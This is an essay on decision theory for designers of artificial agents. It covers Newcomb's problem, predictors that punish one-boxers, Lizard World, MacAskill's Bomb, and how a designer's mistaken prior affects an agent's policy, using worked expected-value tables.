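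The second reading seems right for a designer who can change the policy without changing the trait. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction only on the name of the company that made the agent. If the company gives half of a batch the one-boxing policy and the other half the two-boxing policy, box B will be full equally often for both, and each two-boxer will earn $1,000 more. A designer who counts such predictors as responsive makes the same mistake as one who counts coin-tossers, and higher accuracy does not reduce the cost.

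Splitting a batch this way would also show the designer which sort of predictor she faces. MacDermott and colleagues observe that one can calculate evidential expected utilities from records of how similar agents behaved and what they earned, but that estimating the effect of an action requires an experiment that assigns actions at random. The same holds for policies. The experiment will mislead her if the predictor can foresee the assignment in some other way.

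Neal thinks a predictor could reach something like 99.99% accuracy with human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail, and he would take one box against such a predictor. A participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and would want the real person to get the money even if she were the simulation, then by purely causal reasoning one-boxing has an expected gain over two-boxing of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

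Simulating people on this scale is far beyond present technology, but Neal points out that it would be easy to simulate an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment. The predictor could copy the AI's state and run the copy on a faster machine.

### When the predictor makes the forecast

Lewis held that the predictor in Newcomb's problem could make its forecast before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no causal influence on the forecast. But the timing matters to a designer who reasons causally, because she acts before the agent and may be able to influence a forecast that the agent can't.

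Cooper and colleagues note that the policy that causal decision theory recommends in advance depends on the standpoint taken and on how the predictor works. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing from any standpoint after the birth.

Suppose a designer installs an artificial agent's policy on Monday. One predictor reads the agent's code on Tuesday, while another made its forecast on Sunday, based on how earlier models behaved. A designer who follows causal decision theory wants the agent to one-box against the first predictor, because her choice of policy affects its forecast, and to two-box against the second. If she wrongly believes that both will read the code, she will have the agent one-box against both, and it will forgo $1,000 whenever it meets the second.

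A designer who follows functional decision theory would ask instead whether the forecast came from a model of the decision procedure. If the Sunday predictor had foreseen which policy she would install by simulating her at work, she would choose one-boxing even though the forecast was already fixed. Two designers who agree on all the facts can therefore want different policies, and this disagreement is separate from any factual mistake.

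What counts as a fixed trait also depends on how far ahead the designer looks. Suppose a predictor forecasts each year's agents from the behaviour of the previous year's batch. No agent can affect the forecast made about it, so each gains $1,000 by two-boxing. But if this year's batch two-boxes, next year's agents will find box B empty and lose $1,000,000 each. A causal designer who cares about future batches will therefore have every batch except the last one-box. If she considers only the current agent, she will treat a responsive predictor as an unresponsive one.

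### What underestimating predictors costs

The designer in that last example errs in the opposite direction, which can be far more expensive. The table below compares the two errors. For Newcomb's problem with an opaque box B, the percentages are the predictor's accuracy, and for ransom they are the share of extortionists who predict perfectly.

| Problem | Designer assumes 99%, truth is 50% | Designer assumes 50%, truth is 99% |
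|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, $1,000,000 prize | $1,000 | $979,000 |
| Newcomb, $3,000 prize | $1,000 | $1,940 |
| Ransom | $400,000 | $90,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that wrongly believes in a predictor loses at most the contents of box A, while an agent that overlooks a good predictor can lose nearly the whole prize. A designer in doubt should therefore lean towards one-boxing, especially when the prize is large. With ransom, an agent that refuses to pay risks $1,000,000 to save $100,000, so a designer in doubt should lean towards paying. An agent that may face both problems needs separate estimates for the two kinds of predictor, because a readiness to believe in predictors that helps in Newcomb's problem can lead to heavy losses with ransom.

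## Predictors that punish one-boxers

An anti-predictor gives less to agents disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem than to agents disposed to two-box. The predictor may base the payment on what the agent would do in the current problem, what the agent would do in a different problem, or which decision theory the agent uses. A designer who overlooks anti-predictors can lose $1,000,000 at every encounter, far more than the $1,000 in box A.

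An anti-predictor who predicts the agent's choice in the current problem reverses the usual rule and fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes. This doesn't harm an agent that knows the rule. If she is right 99% of the time, two-boxing is worth $991,000 on average and one-boxing $10,000, so causal, evidential and updateless agents all take both boxes. The reversed rule causes trouble only if the agent can't tell which rule the predictor is using. Suppose predictors never err and a share *r* of them use the reversed rule. One-boxing is then worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better as long as *r* is below 49.95%.

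### Newcomb's Revenge

Knowing the rule doesn't protect an agent if the predictor responds to what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives an example in reply to the suggestion that people should bind themselves to one-boxing before they have heard of any predictor. The argument for binding is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem and no worse anywhere else, but Schwarz denies the second claim.

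In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to work out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She left the opaque box empty if she concluded that the agent would one-box there, and put in $1 million if she concluded that it would two-box.

Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon's prediction was about a different choice. One commenter asked whether a functional decision theorist would commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in Revenge. Schwarz agreed that she would, but pointed out that she leaves Revenge with $1,000, while an agent who would two-box in both problems leaves with $1,001,000.

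*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* calls the same case the "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" and calculates that an agent facing it and Newcomb's Problem once each would earn a total of $1,002,000 by two-boxing or $1,001,000 by one-boxing. The post concludes that functional decision theory is not a strict advance on causal decision theory, because nobody can justify saying that one problem is more likely than the other.

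That conclusion depends on equal frequencies. With perfect prediction, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in each Newcomb problem and loses $1,000,000 in each Revenge problem. If the agent will meet *n* Newcomb problems and *m* Revenge problems, one-boxing is the better disposition when

999,000 · *n* > 1,000,000 · *m*

or when there are just over 1,001 Newcomb problems for every 1,000 Revenge problems. A designer who set the frequency of Revenge to zero would install one-boxing. The table shows what this costs her per encounter, depending on the true share of Revenge problems among all the agent's encounters.

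| True share of Revenge | One-boxing disposition earns | Two-boxing disposition earns | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $750,250 | $251,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | $500 |
| 60% | $400,600 | $601,000 | $200,400 |
| 90% | $100,900 | $901,000 | $800,100 |

If 25% of predictors punish one-boxers, the agent earns about a quarter less than the designer expected, but the designer would have installed the same disposition if she had known. Once the share passes one half, her mistaken belief costs the agent almost $20,000 more for every extra percentage point.

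The break-even point is close to one half only because the prize is much larger than the sure $1,000. With a prize of $3,000, one-boxing gains $2,000 in a Newcomb problem and loses $3,000 in a Revenge problem, so it breaks even when Revenge problems make up 40% of the total. If the predictors are also right only 80% of the time, the break-even point falls to 31%. The prizes may also differ between the two problems. A single demon offering $100 million would cancel the gains from about 100 ordinary Newcomb problems, so a designer has to weight the frequency of each problem by the amount at stake.

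An updateless agent with a suitable prior can cope with Newcomb's Revenge. If Revenge is common enough under its prior, the agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem because that policy scores highest. It can also learn how common Revenge is. If the designer thought the demons were probably rare but gave some weight to a world full of them, the best policy may be to one-box in Newcomb problems at first and switch to two-boxing after meeting enough demons. Later demons will pay such an agent, provided they base payment on what it would do in a Newcomb problem now rather than what it would have done when it was new.

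If the designer gave the demons zero probability, her prior doesn't favour this policy over always one-boxing, because the two differ only in what the agent does after meeting demons.

### Lizard World and the stake

Demski's Lizard World, in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, extends the idea from one other problem to all of them. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward an agent whose policy matches updateful decision theory everywhere except on their own offer. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, updateful agents take both boxes when they can see the million, so the lizards count as anti-predictors for that problem.

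On Earth, the agent faces a counterfactual mugging, where the policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the coin toss. If the lizards have probability *ℓ* and their reward is worth *L*, the agent refuses to pay when

*ℓ* · *L* > (1 − *ℓ*) × $4,950

If the lizards have a probability of 50%, as in Demski's version, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the reward has to exceed about $4.9 million, which a thought experiment can stipulate.

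Here the designer's mistake would be to believe in anti-predictors that don't exist. If there are no lizards, the agent gives up $4,950 in expectation on each new coin toss, even after finding itself on Earth, because it still gives the lizards their prior weight. A designer who worries about Newcomb's Revenge therefore can't make her agent safe just by adding every punisher she can imagine, since an imaginary punisher with a large enough reward can make the agent give up its gains from real predictors.

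An updateless agent can at least collect the lizards' reward, because the lizards judge it only by its actions. Its actions can't help it if people judge it by the theory behind them, as in the world MacAskill imagines in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where people burn functional decision theorists at the stake. He was answering Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed their theory.

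MacAskill thinks the best decision theory for a daughter to follow also depends on what her parent knows. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would want his daughter to follow evidential or functional decision theory. If he knew what was in them and she didn't, he would want her to follow causal decision theory and take both boxes.

Schwarz similarly argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a wise engineer will not build a functional decision theorist if somebody offers such agents only bad and worse options but offers causal decision theorists very good ones. Suppose a designer values her agent at $10 million and expects it to face one Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. Functional decision theory earns her $999,000 more than causal decision theory on that problem, so a 10% chance that somebody will destroy the agent for using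 it makes it the worse choice. Once the agent is running, it can't reduce that risk by changing its actions.

The designer may be able to get some of the same behaviour from causal decision theory by changing what the agent cares about, as Schwarz suggests. An agent that follows causal decision theory but is proud enough to prefer ruining a blackmailer to giving in will also refuse to pay, so it will rarely receive threats. People who punish agents for using functional decision theory would not punish this agent, but people who punish refusal would. The agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

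MacAskill's claim that the best theory to run depends on the world is hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that no theory does best in every setting. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and another who gives it only to evidential decision theorists.

The concession is a problem for a stronger claim in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. The post recommends a general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls this "tautologically good". Newcomb's Revenge doesn't refute this, because in a world full of demons the commitment would be to two-box. But if somebody punishes people for having made the commitment at all, making it can be bad, whatever it requires. The commitment is therefore not tautologically good,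 because it is good only if such punishers are sufficiently rare.

### Whether these problems are unfair

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such cases are unfair. They claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor treats all one-boxers alike, regardless of how or why they one-box, whereas the mind readers treat agents differently depending on their reasoning.

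Schwarz sees no difference between the cases. Newcomb's predictor favours agents disposed to one-box, and the demon in Revenge favours agents disposed to two-box. He also doubts, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that anyone has a neutral definition of fairness. A causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential decision theorist could read "depends on" as a matter of evidence, and would then often do better.

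Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal definition of a fair problem, and describe an awkward case. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the action, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The natural remedy is to test each agent against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to extend this to unfair problems in general.

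Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* uses a slightly different test, which allows payoffs to depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. A problem that pays $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but one that pays $10 only to those who chose X because it comes first in the alphabet is not. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asks why Newcomb's problem should pass, given that the predictor analyses the agent's algorithm, and accepts the answer that only the resulting decision affects the payoff. The same is true of Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon considers what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem but not why. Revenge is therefore fair on a literal reading of Yudkowsky's test, but unfair by the test he published with Soares.

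Demski offers a more precise standard in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He considers only problems that can be drawn as a single-player game tree. A tree shows the chance events, what the player knows at each move and the payoff at the end of each branch. It can't show the player's reasons, so it can't represent a problem that rewards the player for using a particular theory.

A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* objected that one can't draw Newcomb's Revenge without naming Newcomb's problem either, but added that including the Newcomb tree in the drawing would make it a legitimate problem. To include it, the demon could toss a fair coin and set up Newcomb's problem on heads and Revenge on tails. What the agent receives on tails then depends on what it would have done on heads, as in counterfactual mugging. Anyone who considers counterfactual mugging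 fair should consider this game fair too, and the best policy in it is to two-box on heads, which beats one-boxing on heads by $500.

The table compares the tests.

| Test of fairness | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Burning adherents of a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Payoffs depend only on choices and policies | fair | fair | unfair |
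| One can draw it as a single-player game tree | fair | fair, if the tree includes Newcomb's problem | unfair |
| Outcome does not depend on anything outside the agent's present control | unfair | unfair | unfair |

Demski's standard is the best of the four, because it is precise and doesn't mention any decision theory. It excludes the stake but not Newcomb's Revenge. It also doesn't settle which agent does best, since that depends on how one scores the tree. Updateless agents choose the plan that scores highest from the start, while causal decision theorists also want the plan to be best from each later point. MacAskill's complaint that each theory wins by its own measure therefore still applies.

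Fairness matters only for judging which theory is rational. A designer whose agent loses a million dollars to a demon loses the same amount whether or not the demon is fair. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* lists a further assumption behind the standard fair problems, that the agent knows in advance what kinds of simulation it might be in. An agent with a mistaken prior may not satisfy that assumption, so even a proof that updateless agents win every fair problem might not apply to it.

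*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) separates the two questions with a comic example. The electrical outlets in a research building scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that the person will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they will stay away, it doesn't shock them either way, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, sees that touching is better in both cases, so he touches every outlet and gets a shock every time.

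Elga mentions that causal decision theorists can reply that anyone who expects to be near many such outlets would benefit from becoming a person who doesn't touch them, but that this doesn't count against the theory. A functional decision theorist can say the same about becoming a two-boxer in a world full of vengeful demons. Even if both are right, a designer would still need to know how many outlets and demons there are.

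### How common punishers are

The most common argument about numbers is that situations which reward trustworthiness far outnumber vengeful demons. Soares argues for its premise in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), where he says that people constantly give away information about how they make decisions, through facial expressions, habits and reputation, and that others act on it. The information only has to be correlated with what the person will do. Soares knows at least two unreliable people who blame bad luck for losing jobs, although neither can hide their unreliability.

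He also gives a simplified example in which a candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000, however she behaves in the interview. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing if she is timid, and if she is bold the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Being timid therefore looks safer during the interview. But people who know they will be timid come across as shy, so those who reason this way don't get the job.

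A commenter on Schwarz's post used Soares's argument against Newcomb's Revenge. The commenter wrote that people often decide whether to trust someone with power based on that person's character, whereas demons who punish good character are rare. Schwarz replied that the argument may oversimplify what people want. Real people care about integrity, reputation and the other person, and many apparent Newcomb problems may disappear once their utilities include these things. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* similarly argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the description. Soares himself notes that a sense of honour changes people's payoffs.

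These doubts suggest that Newcomb problems are rarer, but they don't show that punishers are as common. If both are rare, the designer has less at stake, but which disposition is better still depends on the ratio between them. The commenter is probably right about that ratio where people judge one another's character. A swindler may look for victims who keep promises no matter what, and a crime boss may promote only those he expects to cheat outsiders. But employers, lenders and business partners who prefer trustworthy people surely outnumber them and usually have more to offer.

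This ratio is less certain to hold for artificial agents. People can see how others behave but not which decision theory they follow, so hardly anyone can punish another person for their decision theory. But others can inspect an AI system's code, as MacDermott and colleagues note, so they can punish or exclude the system for how it decides. A designer who bases her estimate on human life could therefore overlook a kind of anti-predictor that people seldom meet.

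Another argument for expecting few punishers is that punishing others uses up resources. An agent that does it for its own satisfaction has less left for its other aims, so one would expect such agents to lose out over time.

This argument gives some reason to discount pointless malice. But the demon in Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's predictor both give away a million dollars to one sort of agent, so it counts equally against both. It also gives no reason to discount the lizards, who get what they want by rewarding updateful behaviour.

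Some punishers may even make a profit. Suppose a gang of extortionists spends $50,000 on each attack against a firm known for refusing to pay. If an attack has more than a 50% chance of persuading another firm to give up the same policy and pay a $100,000 ransom, the gang profits on average. If no other firm gives in, it loses $50,000 each time. Whether punishment is profitable therefore depends on how many onlookers would give in, which the designer must also estimate.

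### Whether every agent has the same problem

Wei Dai replies to Lizard World that a bad enough prior misleads any Bayesian. His point is mainly about rationality, and if he is right, Lizard World is not an objection to updateless choice in particular. Demski answers that updateful agents have more ways to correct such a mistake. Even if Dai is right, this matters to a designer because it affects how long her mistake will last.

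A preference for simple hypotheses might give the lizard hypothesis little weight, since a hypothesis that singles out behaviour on Earth needs a longer description. Demski doubts that this is enough. The lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, so that the hypothesis doesn't have to mention Earth. If utility is bounded, the reward may then be divided among so many worlds that little of it depends on what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards could reward only agents that refuse counterfactual muggings in every world, so that paying once on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

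Strange predictors might also cancel out, like the odd worlds in a broad prior. The commenter who discussed game trees invented a predictor who fills the boxes in a third problem if and only if the agent would one-box in Newcomb's. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem, Revenge and this third problem once each makes $2,002,000 if it is a one-boxer and $1,003,000 if it is a two-boxer. Someone else could add a fourth predictor who favours two-boxers, and so on.

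However, if predictors who reward one-boxing and predictors who reward two-boxing have equal weight and offer equal prizes, their payments cancel, and only the $1,000 in box A affects the decision. A designer who has no idea which kind is more common, and so treats them as equally common, should therefore install two-boxing. To justify one-boxing, she needs a reason to expect more money from predictors who reward it, such as Soares's observations about trust, and that reason has to apply to the predictors her agent will actually meet.

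## Telling a wrong prior from bad luck

An agent that loses by keeping to its policy may have lost a good bet, or it may have relied on odds that its designer should never have given it. The loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether the designer made a mistake. MacAskill's Bomb, a much-discussed objection to functional decision theory, is an extreme case of this problem.

### Bomb

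In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines the last agent in the universe, which must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, forecast that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had forecast Left, she would have put no bomb there. She left a note explaining this, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases.

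Causal and evidential decision theorists take Right and pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends Left, and an updateless agent whose prior matches the story also takes Left. Before it looks, an agent whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while one whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb will almost certainly pay $100. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, the expected loss from the Left policy is $10⁻¹⁷. The Right policy would be better only if death were worse than losing $10²⁶.

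MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each action should choose the action with the highest utility. He expects the reply that good Bayesians are never certain of such things, and answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

A June 2026 post, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, adds that the rarity of the case is irrelevant once the agent can see the bomb. In its example, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. By the time people decide whether to do it, they have already been awake for thirty years. The post grants that a disposition to do such things can be beneficial, but denies that this makes the act rational.

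Demski replied to MacAskill in the comments that an agent which takes Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than an agent which takes Right. He compared complaining about the one case where it finds a bomb to a gambler losing a bet at those odds and then complaining that the bet no longer looks rational. Demski thinks a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-specified way of getting agents into the situation, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. By MacAskill's own figures, agents disposed to take Left almost never find a bomb there.

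Another commenter compared the objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed, and gave an example in which agents that follow Guaranteed Payoffs earn less. A good predictor offers an agent $2 if it calls a fair coin correctly, and asks for $1 if it doesn't. She pays only agents that she expects to pay her when they lose. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps its dollar after losing, because nothing is uncertain by then, so she never pays it. An agent that pays when it loses makes 50 cents a game on average. Paying in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has already rejected the principle.

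The July 2026 post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* says that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct. It also criticizes thought experiments with one enormous payoff for tempting people to choose the safe option out of fear. One of MacAskill's commenters illustrated this with a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death whoever presses it. The commenter expected most people not to press it, although no predictor is involved and they accept far greater risks every day.

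Demski's comparison is a good reply as long as the agent was right about the odds. A gambler who discovers that the casino loaded the dice has a better complaint than one who was only unlucky.

### Doubting the predictor

One commenter remarked that an agent that sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than unlucky, and should therefore take Right. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for an updateless agent.

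Suppose the designer's prior assigns a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb, and the agent is disposed to take Left even if it sees a bomb. The chance that the predictor is reliable but has made an error is about 10⁻²⁴. The chance that she is a coin-tosser and has planted the bomb is 0.000001 × 1/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. So when this agent sees the bomb, the odds that it is dealing with a coin-tosser are about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

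The agent is then almost certain that nobody took its policy into account and that taking Left will kill it for nothing. But the policy still does well under the prior. If death counts as a $10 million loss, taking Left on seeing a bomb costs 5 × 10⁻⁷ × $10 million, or $5, on average, while taking Right costs almost $100, so the updateless agent takes Left and dies.

Let *d* be the prior chance that the predictor tosses a coin. Leaving out the reliable predictor's tiny error rate, Left is the better policy when

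*d*/2 × $10,000,000 < (1 − *d*/2) × $100

or when *d* is below about 1 in 50,000.

| Chance that the predictor tosses a coin | Average cost of taking Left | Average cost of taking Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $99.95 |

If the designer assumed one in a million when she should have assumed one in 100,000, her mistake costs nothing. If she should have assumed one in 1,000, it costs about $4,900. The opposite mistake, assuming one in 1,000 when one in a million was right, costs $95.

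These figures depend on three assumptions: the agent values money linearly, Left is free if it is empty, and every unreliable predictor plants the bomb half the time. If they all planted it every time, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. The figures also depend on the value of the agent's life. With a one-in-a-million doubt about the predictor, the agent takes Right if death is worse than losing $200 million, compared with 10²⁶ dollars if it had no doubt.

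The calculation also assumes that a reliable predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. As one commenter pointed out, MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took that box, and the predictor should not have placed the bomb. So the bomb shows that she made an error, and the real agent can take Right without affecting her forecast, as an updateless agent would. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stating that the forecast was about an agent that sees a bomb.

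The same commenter noticed that an agent which sees the bomb might be the simulation. Someone who cares only about himself could then reason that his choice doesn't matter if he is simulated, but that taking Left will kill him if he is real, so he should take Right. An updateless agent can't be selfish in this way, because its utility function ranges over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any copy as "me". The commenter thought this might be a problem for a theory of human choice, but saw little reason to build an AI with such selfish values.

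The bomb is evidence that the predictor is unreliable only if the agent is disposed to take Left. An agent disposed to take Right expects a reliable predictor to plant the bomb, so seeing it raises the odds that the predictor is reliable from about one million to one to about two million to one.

### What makes a prior wrong

In the example with a doubt of one in a million, the bomb shows that this predictor almost certainly tossed a coin, but not that the designer gave such predictors too little weight. Under her prior, one in two million agents disposed to take Left finds a bomb, and nearly all of those have met a coin-tosser. The agent is in a situation that the designer allowed for and judged worth risking.

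Several losses would be more informative. Suppose 1,000 agents disposed to take Left each face a different predictor, and five find bombs. The designer's prior implied an expected total of 0.0005 bombs, but the expected total would be five if 1 predictor in 100 tossed a coin. She now has good reason to think her figure was too low.

Whether the agents themselves can draw this conclusion depends on how the designer arrived at one in a million. If a bomb meant a $10 million fine instead of death, an agent could play again. If she treated every predictor as a separate one-in-a-million risk, an agent that has found ten bombs in a row will regard them as unrelated accidents and take Left again. But she could also have reached the figure by assigning a 1 in 10,000 chance to a world where 1 predictor in 100 tosses a coin. An agent with that prior should take Right after finding one bomb, since Left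 would now cost $50,000 on average. This assumes that the next predictor forecasts what the agent will do given its actual history. An agent with either prior should take Left at the first encounter, but only the second prior allows for coin-tossers being common.

The test with 1,000 agents uses frequencies to assess the prior. In a note to *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski calls a coin toss fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence that comes out close to 50-50 and has no other pattern he could exploit. In the comments, he applies a similar idea to the digits of π. Paying Omega seems compelling to him if the bet is on a digit far along the expansion, but less so for an early one.

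Observed frequencies are hard to use for Bomb because nobody could have measured an error rate of one in 10²⁴. A predictor who had made one forecast per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10¹⁸. The figure has to come from a theory of how she works, and the chance that the theory is wrong is likely to be far greater than one in 10²⁴. A designer would need to test about 150,000 predictors and find no coin-tosser to be 95% confident even that fewer than 1 in 50,000 tosses a coin.

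A prior can also be wrong because the designer ignored evidence she had. Suppose she had read a report that 2 out of 1,000 predictors turned out to be frauds, and she still set the probability of fraud at one in a million. Her prior was wrong on the day she installed it, even if her agent never meets a fraud. If the report appeared a year after she installed the prior, she did not make this mistake.

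Meacham makes a similar distinction in a note about agents who do badly as judged by the objective chances. If the agent doesn't know the chances, he argues, its poor results reflect only its ignorance and are no objection to its decision theory. If it does know them, its poor results are unsurprising, because its initial credences violate something like the Principal Principle, the rule that one's confidence in an event should match what one takes its chance to be.

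Finally, the designer may use all her evidence but reason from it badly. Suppose she has tested 1,000 predictors and found no coin-tossers. If she adopts the observed frequency, she will set the doubt at zero and build an agent that takes Left. If she follows Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, she will set it at 1 in 1,002 and build an agent that takes Right. Adopting the observed frequency is the worse method, because 1,000 cases can't justify certainty. But if only one predictor in a million tosses a coin, the designer who used that method gets the better policy by luck.

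The corrected probabilities in the cost formula depend on the evidence the designer had when she built the agent, and on sound principles for using it. If later frequencies differ from her prior, that can be evidence that she reasoned badly, but it doesn't prove it, since even a well-reasoned prior can fail to match them through bad luck.

By this standard, few real designers could justify an agent that takes Left in Bomb, because few could justify a doubt below 1 in 50,000. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* concedes that anyone who really found themselves in such an unlikely situation should rethink their assumptions and wonder whether they had gone mad. The post sets this aside because the thought experiment fixes the agent's beliefs, but a designer has to rethink her assumptions, and has to do it in advance. If she leaves this to the agent, a reliable predictor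 will foresee that the agent changes its mind on seeing a bomb, and will plant one.

### Which initial beliefs count

So far the agent has used whatever prior the designer gave it. Meacham's cohesive decision theory leaves room for other choices. It scores a policy σ by

*CoEU*(σ) = Σ *ic*(*w* : σ) · *iu*(*w*)

where *w* ranges over possible worlds, *ic*(*w* : σ) is the agent's initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows σ, and *iu*(*w*) is the initial utility of *w*. You can read the supposition causally or evidentially. The agent performs whatever act the highest-scoring policy assigns to its present situation. Since that situation includes its current credences, what the agent has learned still affects what it does.

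Meacham reports a common complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences instead of its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. If the complaint is that nobody has shown that acting on initial credences is right, he replies that doing so gives more intuitive verdicts than standard theory in several cases. These replies defend the use of initial credences in general, but they don't address what a designer should do if those credences were wrong. That depends largely on what "initial credences" means, and Meacham offers several readings.

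The most literal reading is the agent's first credences. For an artificial agent, these are whatever the designer installed, so the agent is completely bound by her error. If she wrote one in a million where her evidence supported one in 1,000, the agent takes Left. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because it seems arbitrary to prefer an agent's first credences to, say, its last.

He finds it more attractive to use ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians believe that these are the same for everyone. On their view, a designer's error doesn't bind the agent, because it doesn't change the correct ur-prior. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ur-priors, so an odd prior might be the agent's legitimate starting point, in which case it would bind. On either view, the agent can observe evidence about predictors,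 and its policy can respond to that evidence. If the designer ignored the report about frauds, an agent that reads it can still take it into account.

A third suggestion, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. An ideal subject doesn't overlook reports or treat a clean record of 1,000 cases as proof, so the agent doesn't have to act on errors of that kind. But an ideal subject can be unlucky. If she would also have given the doubt a probability of one in a million, the agent has to take Left when it sees the bomb.

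The agent may not know what its initial credences were, or what they ought to have been. Meacham's second formula therefore averages over its present opinions on the matter:

*CoEU*₂(σ) = Σᵢ *cr*(*icᵢ*) · Σ *icᵢ*(*w* : σ) · *u*(*w*)

Here *cr*(*icᵢ*) is the agent's current confidence that *icᵢ* was its initial credence function, and *u* is its current utility function. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its initial doubt was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 1,000. If it gives 1 in 1,000 a probability of 2%, the average doubt is just above 1 in 50,000, so the agent takes Right.

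Whether this formula helps with a designer's error depends on what the agent is estimating. If it is estimating its literal first credences, it becomes certain of them once it looks up the number she wrote, and it must then act on her mistake. If it is instead estimating an ur-prior or the credences of an ideal subject, learning that she ignored a report can move its estimate away from her number.

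In the second case, the agent has to avoid hindsight, because seeing the bomb doesn't change what an ideal subject would have believed beforehand. If the agent takes the bomb as proof that its initial doubt should have been larger, it will take Right whenever it sees one, and reliable predictors will charge it $100 every time. To call the prior wrong, it needs grounds that it would also have had if Left had been empty, such as the neglected report. Whether learning of the error releases the agent from a policy it has already adopted is a separate question, which the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit debated.

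In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to. He doesn't think it's a decisive objection that this can mean knowingly choosing a lower payoff. But he finds it "extremely unclear" from what epistemic position one should evaluate policies. Bomb supports his emphasis, since whether an agent should take Left or Right depends on which initial beliefs it uses.

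### Whether a prior can be mistaken at all

All of this assumes that a prior can be wrong. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski argues the point with an imaginary Bayesian, who holds that priors are subjective and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own, because it is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give. The Bayesian cites Ben Levinstein's work on the value of beliefs for later decisions. By an agent's own calculations, the beliefs it already has tend to be the most valuable.

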